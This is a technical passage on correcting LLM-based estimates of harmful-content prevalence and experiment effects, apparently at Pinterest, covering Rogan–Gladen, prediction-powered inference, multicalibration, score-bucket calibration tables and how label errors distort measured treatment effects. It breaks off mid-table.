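Chen and colleagues also found large differences in practice when they used about 40 to 50 human votes from Chatbot Arena to correct two LLMs' estimates of how often people preferred one AI model to another. The 90% confidence intervals were on average 27–30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with PPI and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. But at least one of the two LLMs was barely better than chance at predicting the votes. In the rare-harm example, Rogan–Gladen's interval would be only about one and a half times as wide as PPI++'s.

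Pinterest's LLM also returns a confidence value with each label, which could make the correction more precise. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and Van Der Laan, 2026) first uses human labels to adjust a model's scores to better match actual outcomes, then applies PPI. In simulations and experiments on real data, this often beat ordinary PPI and did about as well as PPI++ or better.

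### If prevalence has changed since the validation sample

The efficiency results assume that the validation sample comes from the same population as the data being corrected. If a platform reuses old validation labels, Rogan–Gladen has an advantage. Lee and colleagues show that when prevalence changes but r and f stay the same, Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased and PPI does not.

Suppose the platform collected its validation sample when true prevalence was 0.1%, and prevalence has since risen to 0.5%. With the same r and f, the LLM's labels now give a prevalence of 0.55%.

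| Method | Estimate when true prevalence is 0.50% |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50% |
| PPI | 0.46% |
| PPI++ | 0.27% |

PPI subtracts the old difference of 0.09 percentage points, although the LLM now misses more violations. PPI++ does much worse because it still treats about half of the LLM's flags as wrong, when about 82% of them are now correct. PPI++ is the most precise method when the validation sample is fresh, but here it is the least accurate, and less accurate than no correction.

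Pinterest checks a random part of each day's sample, which largely avoids this problem, but pooling several weeks of checks would bring some of it back. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) explains that any method that applies a calibration to new data has to assume that something stays the same, and that methods differ in what they assume. Rogan–Gladen is the safer choice if violations become more or less common while the LLM's error rates stay the same, but it fails if those rates change.

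### Multicalibration

The LLM's error rates can change when the mix of content changes, even if it treats every photo as before. Suppose swimwear gets 1% of views in spring. The LLM flags 10% of swimwear views, including every violating one, but only 1% of swimwear views are violating. It makes no mistakes on other content, and violations in that content make up 0.09% of all views. True prevalence is 0.10% and measured prevalence is 0.19%.

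In summer, swimwear's share of views rises to 3%, while the LLM's behaviour and the share of violations within each kind of content stay the same. True prevalence rises only slightly, to 0.12%, but the LLM's estimate doubles.

| Method | Summer estimate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.39% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the spring error rates | 0.30% |
| Counting every flag at the spring average (53% correct) | 0.20% |
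| Counting swimwear flags as 10% correct and others as 100% correct | 0.12% |

The last method works because it has a separate correction for each kind of content. *Multicalibration* extends this to many groups, which can overlap, such as countries, languages and subjects. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines it as requiring the differences between the true labels and the predictions to average zero within each group and each band of predicted probability. If the model gives each of a set of French videos a 20% chance of violating the policy, about 20% of them should violate it, and the same should hold for swimwear photos, new posts and every other group. Ordinary calibration requires this only on average across all content.

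In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) apply the method to prevalence under *covariate shift*, where the mix of content changes but content of a given kind is as likely to be violating as before. They show that the usual corrections can fail under such a shift, but multicalibration is enough to make the prevalence estimate unbiased. In their simulation, the standard methods' bias grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the truth.

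Linder and colleagues then tried the method on two real problems. They estimated employment rates across US states with data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and used an LLM to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both. The political text task is more like content moderation, because an LLM's accuracy can vary between countries in both. Employment is far more common than most forbidden content, so the survey result is weak evidence of how well the method would work at a prevalence of 0.1%.

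The idea builds on *Universal adaptability*, which showed that one estimator, built from a single source population, could compete with methods that adjust separately for each new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related result for covariate shift. The method is also practical at large scale. Meta uses *MCGrad* (2025), a multicalibration program, on hundreds of machine learning models that together make more than a million predictions per second.

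The main obstacle for rare harms is the number of human labels needed. Linder and colleagues warn that the calibration data should cover the main ways in which populations may differ. If a platform needs 25,000 random checks to estimate one false positive rate, it might need 250,000 for the same precision in each of ten countries. Drawing more of the checks from flagged items would reduce the total, and multicalibration methods can share information between groups, but the estimate for a country with no human labels would still depend on evidence from elsewhere.

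Multicalibration also doesn't protect against every change. If users start using an innocent phrase to advertise forbidden content, posts with that phrase become more likely to be violating, but the model still scores them as it did before. Revising the policy can likewise change how likely a post is to be violating without changing its score. In either case, the platform needs new labels.

### When the human labels are wrong

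All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Any mistakes the reviewers make will carry into the corrected figure.

Suppose true prevalence is 0.10%, and the people checking the LLM catch 95% of violations but wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless views. Their labels would give a prevalence of

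0.95 × 0.10% + 0.05% × 99.9% = 0.145%

With enough checks, the corrected estimates from Rogan–Gladen and PPI would both converge to 0.145%. That is about halfway from 0.19% to the true prevalence, and a larger validation sample would not bring them any closer.

The reviewers' mistakes would also make the LLM look worse than it is. About a third of the views they called violating would be harmless, and the LLM would correctly clear most of these. If the LLM's errors were unrelated to the reviewers', its recall would appear to be 59% instead of 90%. A team that responded by making the prompt flag more content could make the metric less accurate.

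Specialists should make fewer such mistakes, and a platform could save their time by having them review only the items on which the LLM and the first reviewer disagree. This would correct many errors but miss any that the two share. If both tend to mistake the same swimwear for nudity, no specialist would see those photos. The platform could estimate how common these shared errors are by also sending the specialists a random sample of the items on which the two agree, especially those both labelled as violations.

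Simple agreement rates are little help in judging whether reviewers are reliable. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of the same 10,000 views, but only 10 of the flagged views are the same. They still agree on 99.8% of all views. Tian and colleagues instead use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 99.6%, so kappa is only 0.50. Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign of an ambiguous policy or failed training, and reviews both.

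Some disputed labels are not mistakes, because the written policy may not clearly cover the item. Until specialists clarify the policy, publishing a single corrected figure can make the estimate look more certain than it is. If 6 of the 27 violations in the PPI example were disputed, counting them as harmless would lower the estimate from 0.098% to 0.074%, and the platform could publish both numbers.

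It could also give a disputed item a fractional label, such as 0.6 if six of ten specialists think it violates the policy. PPI can use fractional labels without changing its formula, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires every item to be either violating or harmless. The result would then measure the share of what users saw that the average specialist would call a violation, which differs slightly from the share that broke the rules.

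## Building the proxy from classifier scores

To measure each arm of an experiment the way it measures the whole platform, Pinterest would need about 60,000 LLM labels per arm per day. Even with that many randomly chosen impressions, the 95% interval for a category that makes up 3.4% of an arm's impressions would be about ±0.15 percentage points. Pinterest's experiments would need about a billion labels a year for each category, enough to measure 46 arms every day.

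A billion labels a year is about 2.7 million a day. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's labelling system processes a little over a million items a day for all its policies. At about 3,500 tokens per item, a billion labels would use about 3.5 trillion tokens.

The proxy avoids this cost by reusing one platform-wide labelled sample in every experiment.

### From scores to a prevalence estimate

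A score is not a probability, so a platform can't estimate prevalence by averaging the scores in an arm. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* simulated a dataset in which 20% of items belonged to a category, but the average score was 39.7%. Calibrating the scores with up to 2,000 labelled items brought the estimate to 20.4%. Counting the items above a cut-off is also unreliable, because an item just above the cut-off counts as much as one that scores almost 1.

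Pinterest's method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of scores into buckets, such as 0.7 to 0.8.
2. Use the LLM-labelled sample to estimate the prevalence in each bucket. These estimates form the calibration table.
3. Calculate from the impression logs what share of the arm's impressions fell in each bucket.
4. Multiply each share by the bucket's prevalence, and add up the results.

The prevalence in bucket k is

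qₖ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / (m × Nₖ)

where the sum runs over the sampled items in that bucket. As before, Cᵢ is an item's impressions, Yᵢ is the LLM's label, pᵢ is the draw probability and m is the number of draws in the whole sample. Nₖ is the number of impressions in the bucket across the platform, which Pinterest knows from its logs. If xₖ is the share of an arm's impressions that fell in bucket k, then

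proxy = Σ xₖqₖ

Suppose there are only two score buckets, high and low, and the LLM makes no errors. The treatment halves the share of impressions in the high bucket and replaces them with impressions in the low bucket.

| Bucket | Platform impressions | Violating impressions | Bucket prevalence | Share of control arm | Share of treatment arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 95% |
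| High | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The proxy for each arm is

control: 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.09%

treatment: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.095%

The treatment effect is therefore −0.995 percentage points, a fall of about 48%. It comes entirely from the change in the bucket shares, because both arms use the same calibration table.

The control arm has the same mix of scores as the platform, so its proxy equals the platform's LLM reference of 209,000 violating impressions out of 10 million. This agreement follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence that the proxy works. Only an arm or segment that differs from the platform as a whole can test the proxy.

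### Choosing the buckets

Pinterest divides the scores into ten buckets of equal width. Most content gets a low score, so when Pinterest sampled by impressions alone, about 80% of the sample fell in the bucket below 0.1. Each bucket above 0.3 received about 2%, or fewer than 200 items in a sample of 10,000. If the prevalence in one of these buckets were 20%, 200 labels would give a 95% interval of about ±5.5 percentage points.

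Sampling by impressions times score put at least 7% of the sample in every bucket and about 16% in the highest. With 700 labels in a bucket, the interval would narrow to about ±3 points.

The high buckets can also receive too many labels. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 labels in the two-bucket example, assuming the labelled impressions in each bucket are chosen at random.

| Labels in the low bucket | Labels in the high bucket | Standard error of the control arm's prevalence |
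|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (sampling by impressions) | 1,000 | 0.13 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.07 points |
| 500 | 9,500 | 0.13 points |

Splitting the labels equally between the buckets roughly halves the standard error, but taking 95% of them from the high bucket removes that gain. Violations are so rare in the low bucket that 500 labels from it would more often than not include none. An error in that bucket's estimated prevalence matters because the bucket holds 90% of the control arm's impressions.

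The number of buckets involves a similar trade-off. Too few buckets discard information in the scores, while too many leave each estimate with too few labels, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Wide buckets are a particular problem when a treatment affects only part of a bucket. Suppose the high bucket contains equal numbers of impressions from two score ranges, with prevalences of 10% and 30%. If the treatment removes only the impressions in the range with 30% prevalence, true overall prevalence falls from 2.09% to 0.595%. The proxy still applies the bucket's original average of 20% to the remaining impressions, so it gives 1.095% and misses a third of the reduction.

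One remedy is to use narrower buckets near the thresholds that product teams are likely to test. A filter threshold of 0.70, for example, should fall on a bucket edge, as it does with Pinterest's ten buckets. Buckets can be wider where prevalence hardly changes with the score.

Another option is to set the edges so that every bucket has about the same number of items. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) calls this uniform-mass binning, as opposed to fixed-width binning, and balances the number of *labelled* items. Balancing the number of impressions would work badly here because 80% of them score below 0.1, so eight of ten buckets would cover that range, leaving only two for scores from 0.1 to 1.

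Buckets based on rank, such as the top 5% of scores, can also be more stable over time than buckets based on fixed scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* reports that in May 2022 the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, began giving many comments much lower scores. A change like this would move unchanged content into lower fixed buckets, and an old calibration table would then underestimate prevalence. Ranks would stay the same if the new version kept the items in the same order. However, the platform must set the bucket edges using all its traffic. If it ranked each arm separately, the top 5% would always contain 5% of that arm's items, and the proxy could miss the change it is supposed to measure.

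### The stable-bucket assumption

The method assumes that a bucket has the same prevalence in every arm and segment. If 20% of high-bucket impressions are violating across the platform, then 20% must also be violating in the treatment arm, in search results and among users in Brazil.

The approach resembles the *surrogate index*, which economists use to estimate a treatment's long-term effects from short-term measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists its three assumptions. One is that nothing else explains the difference between the treated and untreated groups, which random assignment ensures in an A/B test. The others are *surrogacy* and *comparability*, which *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies to experiments that use LLM responses in place of human ones.

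For Pinterest's proxy, surrogacy means that items with the same score are equally likely to be violating in the control and treatment arms. Comparability means that this likelihood is also the same in the labelled sample that produced the calibration table.

Surrogacy fails if a treatment removes violations in a way the scores do not reflect. Suppose a team demotes posts that many users have reported, and other high-scoring posts take their place. The high bucket still has 10% of impressions, but its prevalence falls from 20% to 10%. True prevalence drops from 2.09% to 1.09%, while the proxy stays at 2.09% and shows no treatment effect.

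*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a failure of comparability in a related setting. The study used GPT-5's judgments of chatbot answers as the standard and calibrated a cheaper LLM judge's scores against them. A calibration based on one chatbot configuration also worked for three others, including one with a different prompt, but it failed for a chatbot deliberately set up to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on average. This failure is a reason to be more cautious when a product change is unlike anything the platform has tried before.

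Persson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Raw LLM predictions recovered only 39% of the treatment effect on people in data from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments, and flexible calibration closed the gap. But they warn that past experiments can only partly support the assumptions behind calibration for a new treatment, because fully checking those assumptions requires measuring the real outcome. At Pinterest, that would mean labelling items from the new experiment's arms.

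### Two kinds of stability

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* contrasts Pinterest's assumption, which it calls a stable calibration curve, with an alternative called stable class-conditional densities. Under the alternative, violating items keep the same distribution of scores, and so do harmless ones, but the proportion of items that are violating can change. In the two-bucket example, 95.7% of violating impressions and 8.2% of harmless ones fall in the high bucket. If these percentages stay fixed, an arm's share of high-bucket impressions is

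x = 95.7% × θ + 8.2% × (1 − θ)

and the platform can solve for the prevalence θ. With two buckets, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with 95.7% as the recall and 8.2% as the false positive rate.

The better method depends on what has changed. The table compares the methods when a filter halves the high bucket's share and when violations that look like the existing ones double.

| Change | True prevalence | Estimate with stable buckets | Estimate with stable score distributions |
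|---|---|---|---|
| Filter halves the high bucket's share | 1.095% | 1.095% | 0% (the formula gives −3.6%) |
| Violations double | 4.18% | 2.45% | 4.18% |

The filter changes how many high-scoring items users see, but the items that remain in the high bucket are as likely to be violating as before, so Pinterest's assumption holds. The alternative fails because it implies that even an arm with no violations would have 8.2% of its impressions in the high bucket, and this arm has only 5%.

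When violations double, the high bucket's share of impressions rises only from 10% to 11.8%, because most of the impressions in it are harmless. Prevalence within the bucket also rises, from 20% to about 34%, but the old calibration table still uses 20%. The proxy therefore rises by only about 17% when prevalence has doubled. A new labelled sample would correct the table if the increase affected the whole platform, but it would barely change the global table if the increase affected only one arm of an experiment or a small segment.

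A proxy based on a fixed table also has a limited range. In the example, its estimate always falls between 0.1% and 20%, even if none or all of the content in an arm is violating.

A stronger classifier reduces the error from choosing the wrong assumption. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* simulated a rise in prevalence from 20% to 60% with the score distributions within each class unchanged. Assuming a fixed calibration curve gave a prevalence estimate of 52.6% with a strong classifier and 23.9% with a weak one. In the opposite test, the calibration curve was stable, but the estimates assumed stable score distributions. The strong classifier gave 63% when true prevalence was about 60%, and the weak one gave 98% when it was about 33%.

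The paper suggests that a stable curve is often the more natural assumption for social media, since the content of a post determines how people judge it. But the curve can still shift if the mix of content within a bucket changes. The paper recommends repeating the estimate with an independent classifier. If the two estimates agree more closely under one assumption, that assumption is more credible.

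### Countries, surfaces and subjects

A classifier calibrated on one population is generally unlikely to stay calibrated on another, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). But Pinterest found that the stable-bucket assumption held across countries and surfaces (the parts of the app where users see content, such as the home feed and search), which supports using one global table for them.

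The assumption can fail between content *verticals* (subject areas such as fashion and gardening), probably because the classifier's errors within a single vertical may all go in the same direction. Most countries and surfaces show a broad mix of subjects, so errors on different subjects likely cancel out in part.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* found that a YouTube comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. Pinterest's surfaces are probably more alike than these three platforms, so the result doesn't contradict Pinterest's finding.

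Differences between verticals can also affect experiments whose results are not broken down by vertical. Suppose the high bucket is half swimwear, with a prevalence of 5%, and half art, with a prevalence of 35%, so its overall prevalence is 20%. If a new recommendation system makes swimwear 80% of the bucket, the true prevalence falls to 11%, but the proxy still uses 20%.

A platform could build a separate calibration table for each vertical, but each estimate would then rest on few labels. Ten buckets in each of 20 verticals would require 200 estimates, so a sample of 10,000 labels would provide an average of only 50 for each. Combining all the verticals makes the estimates more precise but biases them if the verticals differ. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) describes this trade-off for grouped data in general.

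*Partial pooling* is a compromise. For each bucket, it takes a weighted average of the vertical's own estimate and the global one:

pooled estimate = λ × vertical's estimate + (1 − λ) × global estimate

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the vertical's estimate, and τ² measures how much true prevalence varies between verticals. A vertical with many labels has a small σ², so λ is close to 1 and the combined estimate stays close to the vertical's own. With fewer labels, the global estimate gets more weight. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) first corrects each group's estimate with a version of prediction-powered inference, then applies weights of this form, using the data to choose the amount of pooling.

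Suppose the high bucket has a global prevalence of 20%, and true prevalence typically varies between verticals by about 5 percentage points. In the fashion vertical, the LLM flags 8% of the labelled impressions.

| Fashion labels in the high bucket | Weight on fashion's own estimate (λ) | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.46 | 14.5% |
| 400 | 0.93 | 8.8% |

With 25 labels, fashion has only two more flagged impressions than a vertical with no violations, so it makes sense to keep its estimate fairly close to the global one. With 400 labels, the evidence that fashion is different is much stronger.

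Partial pooling works less well for a vertical that is very different from the rest, which is also the kind that most needs its own table. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* notes that the classical method treats such outliers as improbable, and so may pull them too far towards the average. The paper's solution is to choose a separate amount of pooling for each group.

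Partial pooling also requires the platform to choose the groups, which engineers at Meta often found difficult. *MCGrad*, Meta's multicalibration program, needs only a list of features, such as country or subject, and finds the groups where predictions are wrong. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a single calibration curve for 24 of 27 models. A platform could replace the bucket averages with MCGrad's output, giving each item a probability that depends on both its score and its subject.

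### Scale and cost

Pinterest runs the proxy for about 100 experiments and 250 arms a day, in six categories. The experiments include a holdout programme, which keeps some users on an older version of the product to measure the combined effect of many changes. With the same labelling budget, the proxy covers more than 20 times as many arms at once as separate LLM labelling would. It also gives daily results, whereas separate labelling in practice gave one result per arm, and only for a few experiments.

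For each experiment, Pinterest runs a database query that applies the latest calibration table. The query returns the daily prevalence in each arm and the difference between arms, with measures of uncertainty. Adding an experiment therefore requires more computing but no more labels.

Calibration adds no labelling cost at Pinterest because it reuses the daily samples already labelled for the LLM reference. These samples also keep the table up to date as content changes. A company without them would have to pay for a regular calibration sample, but could share the cost among all its experiments. Dobi and colleagues give a range of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for one policy area. At that rate, a year of calibration would take about 4 million to 37 million labels, at most 4% of the billion needed to label every arm separately.

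When a team wants results for individual users, Pinterest can run a simulation that randomly marks each impression as violating or not, with a probability equal to its bucket's prevalence. The simulation gives good estimates of an arm's average prevalence, but it could greatly overstate how many users saw at least one violation. If a user sees the same post five times and the post is in a high bucket with 20% prevalence, the chance that the user saw a violation is 20%. The simulation marks each of the five impressions independently, so it has a 67% chance of marking at least one as violating.

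## How label errors pass into the proxy and the treatment effect

The two-bucket example assumed that the LLM made no errors. Any errors it does make enter the calibration table, and the proxy carries them into every experiment that uses the table. Errors that are equally common in all content make a treatment effect look smaller than it is. Errors that fall mostly on high-scoring content can make it look larger, and errors that are more common in one arm than the other can reverse its sign.

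### Errors in the calibration table

The misclassification equation holds inside each bucket. If θₖ is the true prevalence in bucket k, and rₖ and fₖ are the LLM's recall and false positive rate there, the calibration table will contain

qₖ = rₖθₖ + fₖ(1 − θₖ)

Suppose the LLM has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.5% in both buckets.

| Bucket | Platform impressions | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Harmless impressions flagged | True prevalence | Prevalence in the table |
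|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000,000 | 8,100 | 900 | 44,955 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| High | 1,000,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 18.4% |

The low bucket's entry is nearly six times too high, because about 85% of the impressions the LLM flags there are harmless. The high bucket's entry is slightly too low, because the LLM misses more violations there than it wrongly flags harmless impressions. The proxy for each arm is now

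control: 0.90 × 0.59% + 0.10 × 18.4% = 2.37%

treatment: 0.95 × 0.59% + 0.05 × 18.4% = 1.48%

The control arm's proxy still equals the LLM reference, and both are 0.28 percentage points above the true prevalence of 2.09%. For any arm, the error that the proxy inherits is

Σ xₖ[fₖ − (1 − rₖ + fₖ)θₖ]

where xₖ is again the arm's share of impressions in bucket k. Neither a larger calibration sample nor a longer experiment would reduce this error.

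### Equal error rates shrink the effect

The inherited error is 0.28 points in the control arm and 0.385 points in the treatment arm, so it only partly cancels when the platform subtracts one from the other. With the same r and f everywhere, the measured difference is

(r − f) × (true difference)

Here r − f is 0.895, and the true fall of 0.995 points becomes 0.89 points.

The relative effect shrinks more in this example, from a 47.6% fall to a 37.6% fall. The platform divides the measured difference by the control arm's measured prevalence, M, which includes false positives that the treatment can't remove. This makes the measured relative effect smaller than the true one by the fraction f/M, which is 0.5/2.37, or about 21%.

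The loss is greater for a rare harm. In the earlier example, prevalence halved from 0.10% to 0.05%, but the measured fall was only 24%. The measured absolute fall was 0.045 percentage points instead of 0.050, so a team that reported the change in percentage points would be about 10% too low, compared with more than 50% too low if it reported the percentage change.

Dobi and colleagues use a threshold of a tenth of measured prevalence. If error rates are equal everywhere, leaving f uncorrected up to that threshold can make estimated relative effects up to about a tenth too small.

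Missing the same share of violations in both groups would not change the relative effect. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical clinical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of control patients respond. If the test missed a tenth of the responders in each group, it would find 72% and 36%, and the ratio would still be 2. False positives do change the ratio. In an example from *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, an event affects 10% of one group and 5% of another. If the records capture 90% of the events but also wrongly show one for 5% of unaffected people, the apparent ratio falls from 2 to 1.46.

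Simulations of vaccine studies show the same difference between the two kinds of error. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found that missed cases had almost no effect on the estimate if there were no false positives and recall was the same in both groups. A false positive rate of 1% made the vaccine look less effective than it was in every scenario.

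These shrinkage results all depend on the labeller having the same error rates in both groups. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* advises researchers to justify that assumption in each study. The assumption is especially doubtful for a proxy based on classifier scores, because harmless items with high scores usually look more like violations than harmless items with low scores do.

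### When errors are more common at high scores

Suppose the LLM wrongly flags 10% of the harmless impressions in the high bucket and 0.05% of those in the low bucket, while recall is still 0.9 in both. The table's entries then become 26% for the high bucket and 0.14% for the low one.

| | Control | Treatment | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2.09% | 1.095% | 0.995 points | 47.6% |
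| Proxy, equal error rates | 2.37% | 1.48% | 0.89 points | 37.6% |
| Proxy, more false positives at high scores | 2.73% | 1.43% | 1.29 points | 47.4% |

The proxy now overstates the absolute fall by 30%. When the treatment removes impressions from the high bucket, it also removes many of the LLM's false positives, which the proxy counts as violations. If the other error rates stay the same, the proxy overstates the fall when the false positive rate in the high bucket exceeds about 2.5%. Below that, the violations the LLM misses have a larger effect than its false positives, and the proxy understates the fall.

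The relative fall is almost exactly right only because the LLM's errors happen to inflate the two entries by similar proportions, 30% and 40%. With other error rates, the relative fall could also be far from correct.

Correcting both arms with the same overall error rates makes the estimated effect less accurate. In this example, the LLM's false positive rate across all harmless impressions on the platform is about 0.86%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with that rate and a recall of 0.9 brings the control arm to exactly 2.09%, but it puts the treatment arm at 0.64%. The estimated fall therefore grows to 1.45 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 1.29. A platform that checked only its overall prevalence would miss this error.

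### When the treatment changes the kind of content

The LLM can have different error rates in the two arms even if it labels each photo the same way in both. Suppose all its false positives in the high bucket are swimwear photos, and it flags a quarter of the swimwear there. A new recommendation model removes a tenth of the high bucket's violations but shows users more harmless swimwear. For every 10,000 impressions, the two arms look like this.

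| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in the low bucket | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| Violations in the low bucket | 9 | 9 |
| Impressions in the high bucket | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Violations in the high bucket | 200 | 180 |
| Harmless swimwear in the high bucket | 320 | 540 |
| True prevalence | 2.09% | 1.89% |
| Prevalence from labelling each arm with the LLM | 2.73% | 3.09% |
| Proxy | 2.73% | 3.24% |

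True prevalence falls by 0.20 points, but the LLM's labels show a rise of 0.37 points and the proxy shows a rise of 0.52. The proxy's error is larger because it counts 26% of the additional high-scoring impressions as violations. An audit of the proxy against fresh LLM labels would still find that both show a rise.

In general, labelling each arm with the LLM gives a measured effect of

(r − f)(θ_T − θ_C) + θ_TΔr + (1 − θ_T)Δf

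Here θ_C and θ_T are the true prevalences in the control and treatment arms, r and f are the LLM's recall and false positive rate in the control arm, and Δr and Δf are the differences in those rates, treatment minus control. The first term is the shrunken true effect, −0.18 points in this example. The second term is zero because recall is the same in both arms. The additional swimwear raises the LLM's overall false positive rate from 0.86% in the control arm to 1.42% in the treatment arm, which makes the last term +0.55 points and reverses the sign of the estimated effect.

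Economists call a similar reversal the *surrogate paradox*. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service that uses short-term engagement to predict whether subscribers will stay. A product change could greatly increase engagement among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel, while slightly reducing it among those who were likely to cancel. Engagement would rise overall, but more people would cancel.

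Which items an LLM mislabels can matter more than how many it mislabels. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used an LLM to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and compared their pay with that of other jobs. The LLM had a false positive rate below 1% in every group of similar postings but missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught in the same group, largely because better-paid jobs had longer postings that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. When Farahat kept the same number of misses in each group but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

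The 40% from that study doesn't carry over to Pinterest, because the LLM's label defined the study's groups, whereas Pinterest assigns groups at random and uses the label as the outcome. A similar problem would arise, however, if a product change mostly affected violations an LLM tends to miss. For example, a filter that removed only disguised violations could reduce true prevalence with little effect on the measured figure.

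In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They used 18 LLMs to label data for 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. Compared with the results from human labels, labels from the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smaller models did so for about half. The LLM labels missed real differences more often than they produced false ones, as we would expect if label errors usually shrink effects.

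These rates probably overstate the risk in a product experiment. Two parties' manifestos differ in vocabulary and subject, so an LLM has more opportunity to treat them differently than it does with two experiment arms that show mostly the same posts. Newer models may also do better. But in the same study, error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and many small product effects are likely to fall in that range.

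### Sharing one calibration between groups

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies a comparison with a similar structure. A developer wants to know which of two AI models answers more questions correctly and has an LLM judge their answers. To correct the judge's errors cheaply, the developer has people check one model's answers, calculates the judge's error rates, and applies them to both models. If the judge actually has different error rates for the second model, that model's corrected accuracy will be off by

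[θΔr + (1 − θ)Δf] / (r − f)

where θ is the second model's true accuracy, r and f are the judge's error rates on the first model, and Δr and Δf are the second model's rates minus the first's. The numerator has the same form as the last two terms of the formula for experiment arms. Dividing by r − f then amplifies the error when the judge is weak.

In Fiedler's simulation, one model's true accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than the other's, and r − f was 0.3 for the less accurate model. The bias from using the same calibration for both models grew as the judge became better at assessing the more accurate model. When r − f differed by 0.3 between the models, the shared correction was more biased than the judge's raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals included the true difference less often.

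Fiedler then tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two LLM judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
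|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts gave the difference between Qwen and Gemma the wrong sign, and the shared correction increased the error, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ gave the correct sign, but its estimate of the difference was almost three times too large.

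In biology, the judges' error rates clearly differed between the two models, which was a warning about the results. In mathematics, the evidence for such a difference was inconclusive, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, when the models were almost equal. Switching to PPI++ would not avoid the problem, because Fiedler proves that it becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen when it has to use one model's calibration for both.

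Reversals as large as the one in biology are unlikely in Pinterest's experiments. In the examples here, r − f is about 0.9, so dividing by it adds only about 11% to the error. For the biology questions, r − f was between 0.09 and 0.53. The two arms of an experiment also draw on the same pool of posts, whereas two AI models each write all their own answers.

Small reversals are more plausible when the harm is rare, because the bias then depends almost entirely on Δf. If the LLM wrongly flagged one more of every 10,000 harmless views in the treatment arm than in the control arm, a measured prevalence of 0.19% would appear to rise by about 5%. Xu and colleagues consider relative changes of 2–5% meaningful. They do not report the LLM's error rates by arm, so the size of this risk at Pinterest is unknown.

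### If the classifier learned from the LLM

Training a classifier on an LLM's labels is cheap, but the classifier may learn the LLM's mistakes along with its correct judgments. If the LLM mistakes swimwear for nudity, the classifier will tend to give swimwear high scores. The LLM's false positives then collect in the high bucket, which is what exaggerated the effect above.

The next table uses the first example again, in which the LLM flagged 48,955 harmless impressions and missed 20,900 violating ones. Only the classifier's scores for the mislabelled items change. The labelling errors, the bucket sizes and the treatment stay the same.

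| Classifier | LLM-flagged impressions in the high bucket | True violations in the high bucket | Measured fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
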